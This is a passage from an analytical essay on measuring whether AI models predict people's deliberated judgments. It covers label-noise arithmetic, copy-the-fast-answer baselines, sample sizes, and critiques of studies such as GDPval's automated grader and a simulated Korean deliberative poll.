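If people's verdicts after deliberation match their first reactions on most questions, a model can score well on deliberated labels by predicting first reactions. Suppose the verdict raters usually reach after deliberation differs from their first reaction on 15 percent of yes-or-no items. Suppose also that each deliberated label matches that usual verdict 90 percent of the time, and that errors in different labels are independent.

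A perfect model always gives the stable verdict, so it matches 90 percent of the labels. The share of labels matched by a model that copies the fast answer is

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78.

The copying model has learned nothing about reflection, yet it reaches 87 percent of the ceiling.

A developer might therefore score the models only on items where the recorded slow label differs from the fast answer. The share of such items is

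0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.135 + 0.085 = 0.22.

In 39 percent of these items (0.085 / 0.22), the stable verdict matches the fast answer, and the label differs only because it is wrong. The perfect model disagrees with all of those labels, so it scores only 61 percent. A contrarian model that always reverses the fast answer scores 100 percent, because the developer picked only the items where the label is the reverse of the fast answer.

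The mistake is using the same label to choose the items and score the models. The developer should choose the changed items with one slow label, then score the models with a second, independent one. The second label matches the stable verdict 90 percent of the time on the chosen items, as it does everywhere else, so the perfect model again scores 90 percent.

| Items used | Share of all items | Perfect model | Copies the fast answer | Reverses the fast answer |
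|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 90% | 78% | 22% |
| Changed items, chosen and scored with the same label | 22% | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| Changed items, chosen with one label and scored with another | 22% | 90% | 41% | 59% |
| Changed items, chosen with two matching labels and scored with a third | 13% | 90% | 15% | 85% |

Choosing items with two matching labels removes most of the false changes, but the contrarian model then scores 85 percent. So the developer should also report results on items where the slow label matched the fast answer. The contrarian model gets only 12 percent on those items when it is scored against a second label.

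The remedy fails if the two labels share errors. For example, if the same rater supplies both labels and repeats a third of their earlier answers from memory, the perfect model's score on the changed items drops from 90 to about 80 percent. Using a different rater avoids this problem, but differences of opinion between raters then count as label errors.

Copying the fast answers is also too simple a baseline when people answer with probabilities. In the 2018 data, fast answers near 50 percent often became more confident with time, while confident ones were less likely to change. A fair baseline would learn this pattern and adjust the fast answers accordingly. The study's published results compare its algorithms with guessing 50 percent but not with the participants' fast answers, so they don't show whether the algorithms learned anything beyond first reactions.

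### How many items the comparison needs

The perfect model and the copying model differ on only 15 percent of items, and on those items the label favors the perfect model nine times out of ten. Let D be the share of items on which exactly one of two models matches the label, and d the difference between their scores. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer needs roughly

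n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

items. Here D is 0.15 and d is 0.12, so n is about 80. That would take 80 hours if each slow judgment takes one hour and 400 hours if each takes five.

Real models will usually be harder to distinguish from copying. Suppose a model catches half of the real changes but also reverses 5 percent of the fast answers that reflection would not have changed. It scores 80.6 percent on all items, 2.6 points more than copying, and detecting that difference would take about 1,360 slow labels.

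Testing only on items where people changed their minds takes less labeling and can still show whether the model has learned anything about when they do so. If one label is used to choose these items and another to score them, this model gets 64 percent and the copying model gets 41 percent. Detecting that difference takes about 46 changed items, which requires roughly 210 first labels and 46 second labels. But this test leaves out most of the correct fast answers that the model reversed, so it can't show that the model is better overall than the copying model.

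### Whether matching the ceiling is enough

If a model reaches the ceiling on both changed and unchanged items, no model could predict these labels better. That is enough to support a claim about one fixed procedure, such as PolitiFact's.

But a claim about reflection in general also covers formats whose ceiling nobody has measured. In the earlier invented example, 27 of 34 raters called Romney's claim "false" when their file opened with the unadjusted dollar figures, but only 18 did when it opened with the inflation-adjusted ones. A model that predicts 79 percent "false" is right for the original file but 26 points too high for the reordered one.

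The ceiling can also vary widely with the question. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI systems, measures agreement the same way GDPval does. Its human raters agreed 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent in GDPval, because they were checking objective points such as computed values and required fields. The benchmark's automated grader agreed with people 96.2 percent of the time. That is a strong result for those checks, but it doesn't show that the grader could predict which of two reports a professional would prefer.

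A ceiling measured with forced choice can also mislead because, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out, forced choice can lose information. Suppose every rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable for one claim and picks at random, while for another claim half the raters accept only "yes" and half accept only "no". Forced choice gives a 50–50 split on both. A model could predict both splits perfectly without being able to identify which claim people disagree about.

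### Reading a published claim

A reader can check a claim about predicting considered judgment by looking for five things.

| What to look for | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Repeat judgments by the same people and by different people | Nobody knows how noisy the labels are |
| A ceiling with its uncertainty | A score may look better or worse than it is |
| A baseline that copies the fast answer | The model may predict only first reactions |
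| Raters and formats left out of training | The model may have learned one group's or one format's habits |
| Results on changed items, chosen and scored with different labels | A high average may hide failure where reflection matters |

Published ceilings can be too low. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses 61.0 percent as the standard for its model of peer review, the rate at which one reviewer's preference between two papers matched another's. A standard below 100 percent is sensible, but by the formula for yes-or-no verdicts, a perfect predictor of one reviewer's preferences could score up to 73 percent.

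A ceiling based on few items may be too uncertain to use. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of AI and German tax law, concludes that its automated grader reliably captures the central tendency of expert judgment. But its estimate of the reliability of a single expert's scores, 0.367, comes from three experts and only 20 statements. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.65, so the ceiling on the correlation with the experts' average score could be from about 0.5 to 0.9, too wide a range to tell how much the grader could improve.

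Some studies compare a model with individual people instead. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, had AI judges and people estimate how strongly a chatbot's answer supported a claim. The AI judges' estimates correlated at 0.72 with the consensus of the other raters, and an individual person's at 0.51. Uehara's system for scoring spoken English agreed with the consensus more closely than 81 percent of the trained raters did, though Uehara notes that this doesn't make it as good as the whole panel. Both comparisons used quick or fairly quick ratings, so they also don't show whether the models could predict what people would conclude after more thought.

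### Applying the checklist to an automated grader

The experts in GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison, so a model that predicted their choices would be predicting deliberated judgments. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader to do this. It agreed with the experts 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 70.8 percent agreement among the experts themselves.

The best possible score is probably higher than 70.8 percent. The formula for yes-or-no verdicts also holds for GDPval's measure, which counts a tie as half, and by that formula a perfect grader would score between 71 and 82 percent. The automated grader was therefore between 5 and 17 points below a perfect grader. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the grades for each piece of work but not the tasks, so they leave out variation between tasks and are too narrow for a claim about new ones. The agreement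 figures also compare experts only with each other, so they don't show how often an expert would repeat their own choice.

A useful baseline is to always prefer the human's work. Experts judged the strongest model's work to be as good as or better than the human's 47.6 percent of the time, so this baseline would agree with them at least 52 percent of the time on that model. If another model's work won or tied only 20 percent of the time, the baseline would agree with the experts at least 80 percent of the time, so high agreement is easy to achieve on weak models.

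The study has no record of the experts' first impressions, so nobody can tell whether the grader predicts those impressions or the judgments the experts reached after an hour. Style may also have revealed which model produced some of the work, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

The results also suggest that the grader may not work equally well on new kinds of items. It was based on GPT‑5 and agreed less with the experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own output. The grader couldn't reliably assess 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that required internet access, so the agreement figures leave them out. Every comparison used the same format, so the study supports only the claim that the grader partly predicts the judgments of this kind of expert in this format. Patwardhan and colleagues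 call the grader experimental and don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

### Applying it to a simulated deliberation

Simulating how a whole public would deliberate is more ambitious. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six language models against a 2017 poll in South Korea about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, they created 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six.

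Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0 percent in the first survey, 59.3 percent after they had studied the issue, and 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation. The simulations ended between 30.6 and 49.1 percent, 10 to 29 points too low. A prediction that simply repeated the panel's result from just before the three-day session would have been off by 0.1 points, and one that repeated the first survey by 2.2.

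Two further experiments help explain the simulated changes of opinion. When the simulated citizens couldn't see one another's arguments, final support was within 9 points of its level after debate, which means much of the change didn't depend on discussion. When Jang and colleagues told each simulated citizen the real respondent's first answer, the results moved closer to the panel's, but mostly because the simulated citizens sided with that answer. Someone who saw only the improved totals might have thought the models understood deliberation better.

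When asked directly, all six models also gave the real panel's recommendation, which was to resume construction. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with a fictional plant name. No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel's results, so knowledge of the outcome doesn't explain the errors.

The poll can't show how well the models predict individual changes of mind, because the organizers didn't release individual records from the later surveys. A change from 59.3 to 59.2 percent could mean that hardly anyone switched sides, or that many did in opposite directions, in which case copying would get the total right but many individuals wrong. The simulated debates also lacked the experts, question sessions and moderators of the real event, so a fuller simulation might do better. Copying would probably do worse on other polls, since *DeliberationBench* notes that deliberation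 often shifts average opinion substantially. A stronger test would use one of those polls, with individual records from every survey, and compare the simulation with copying on the people who changed their minds.
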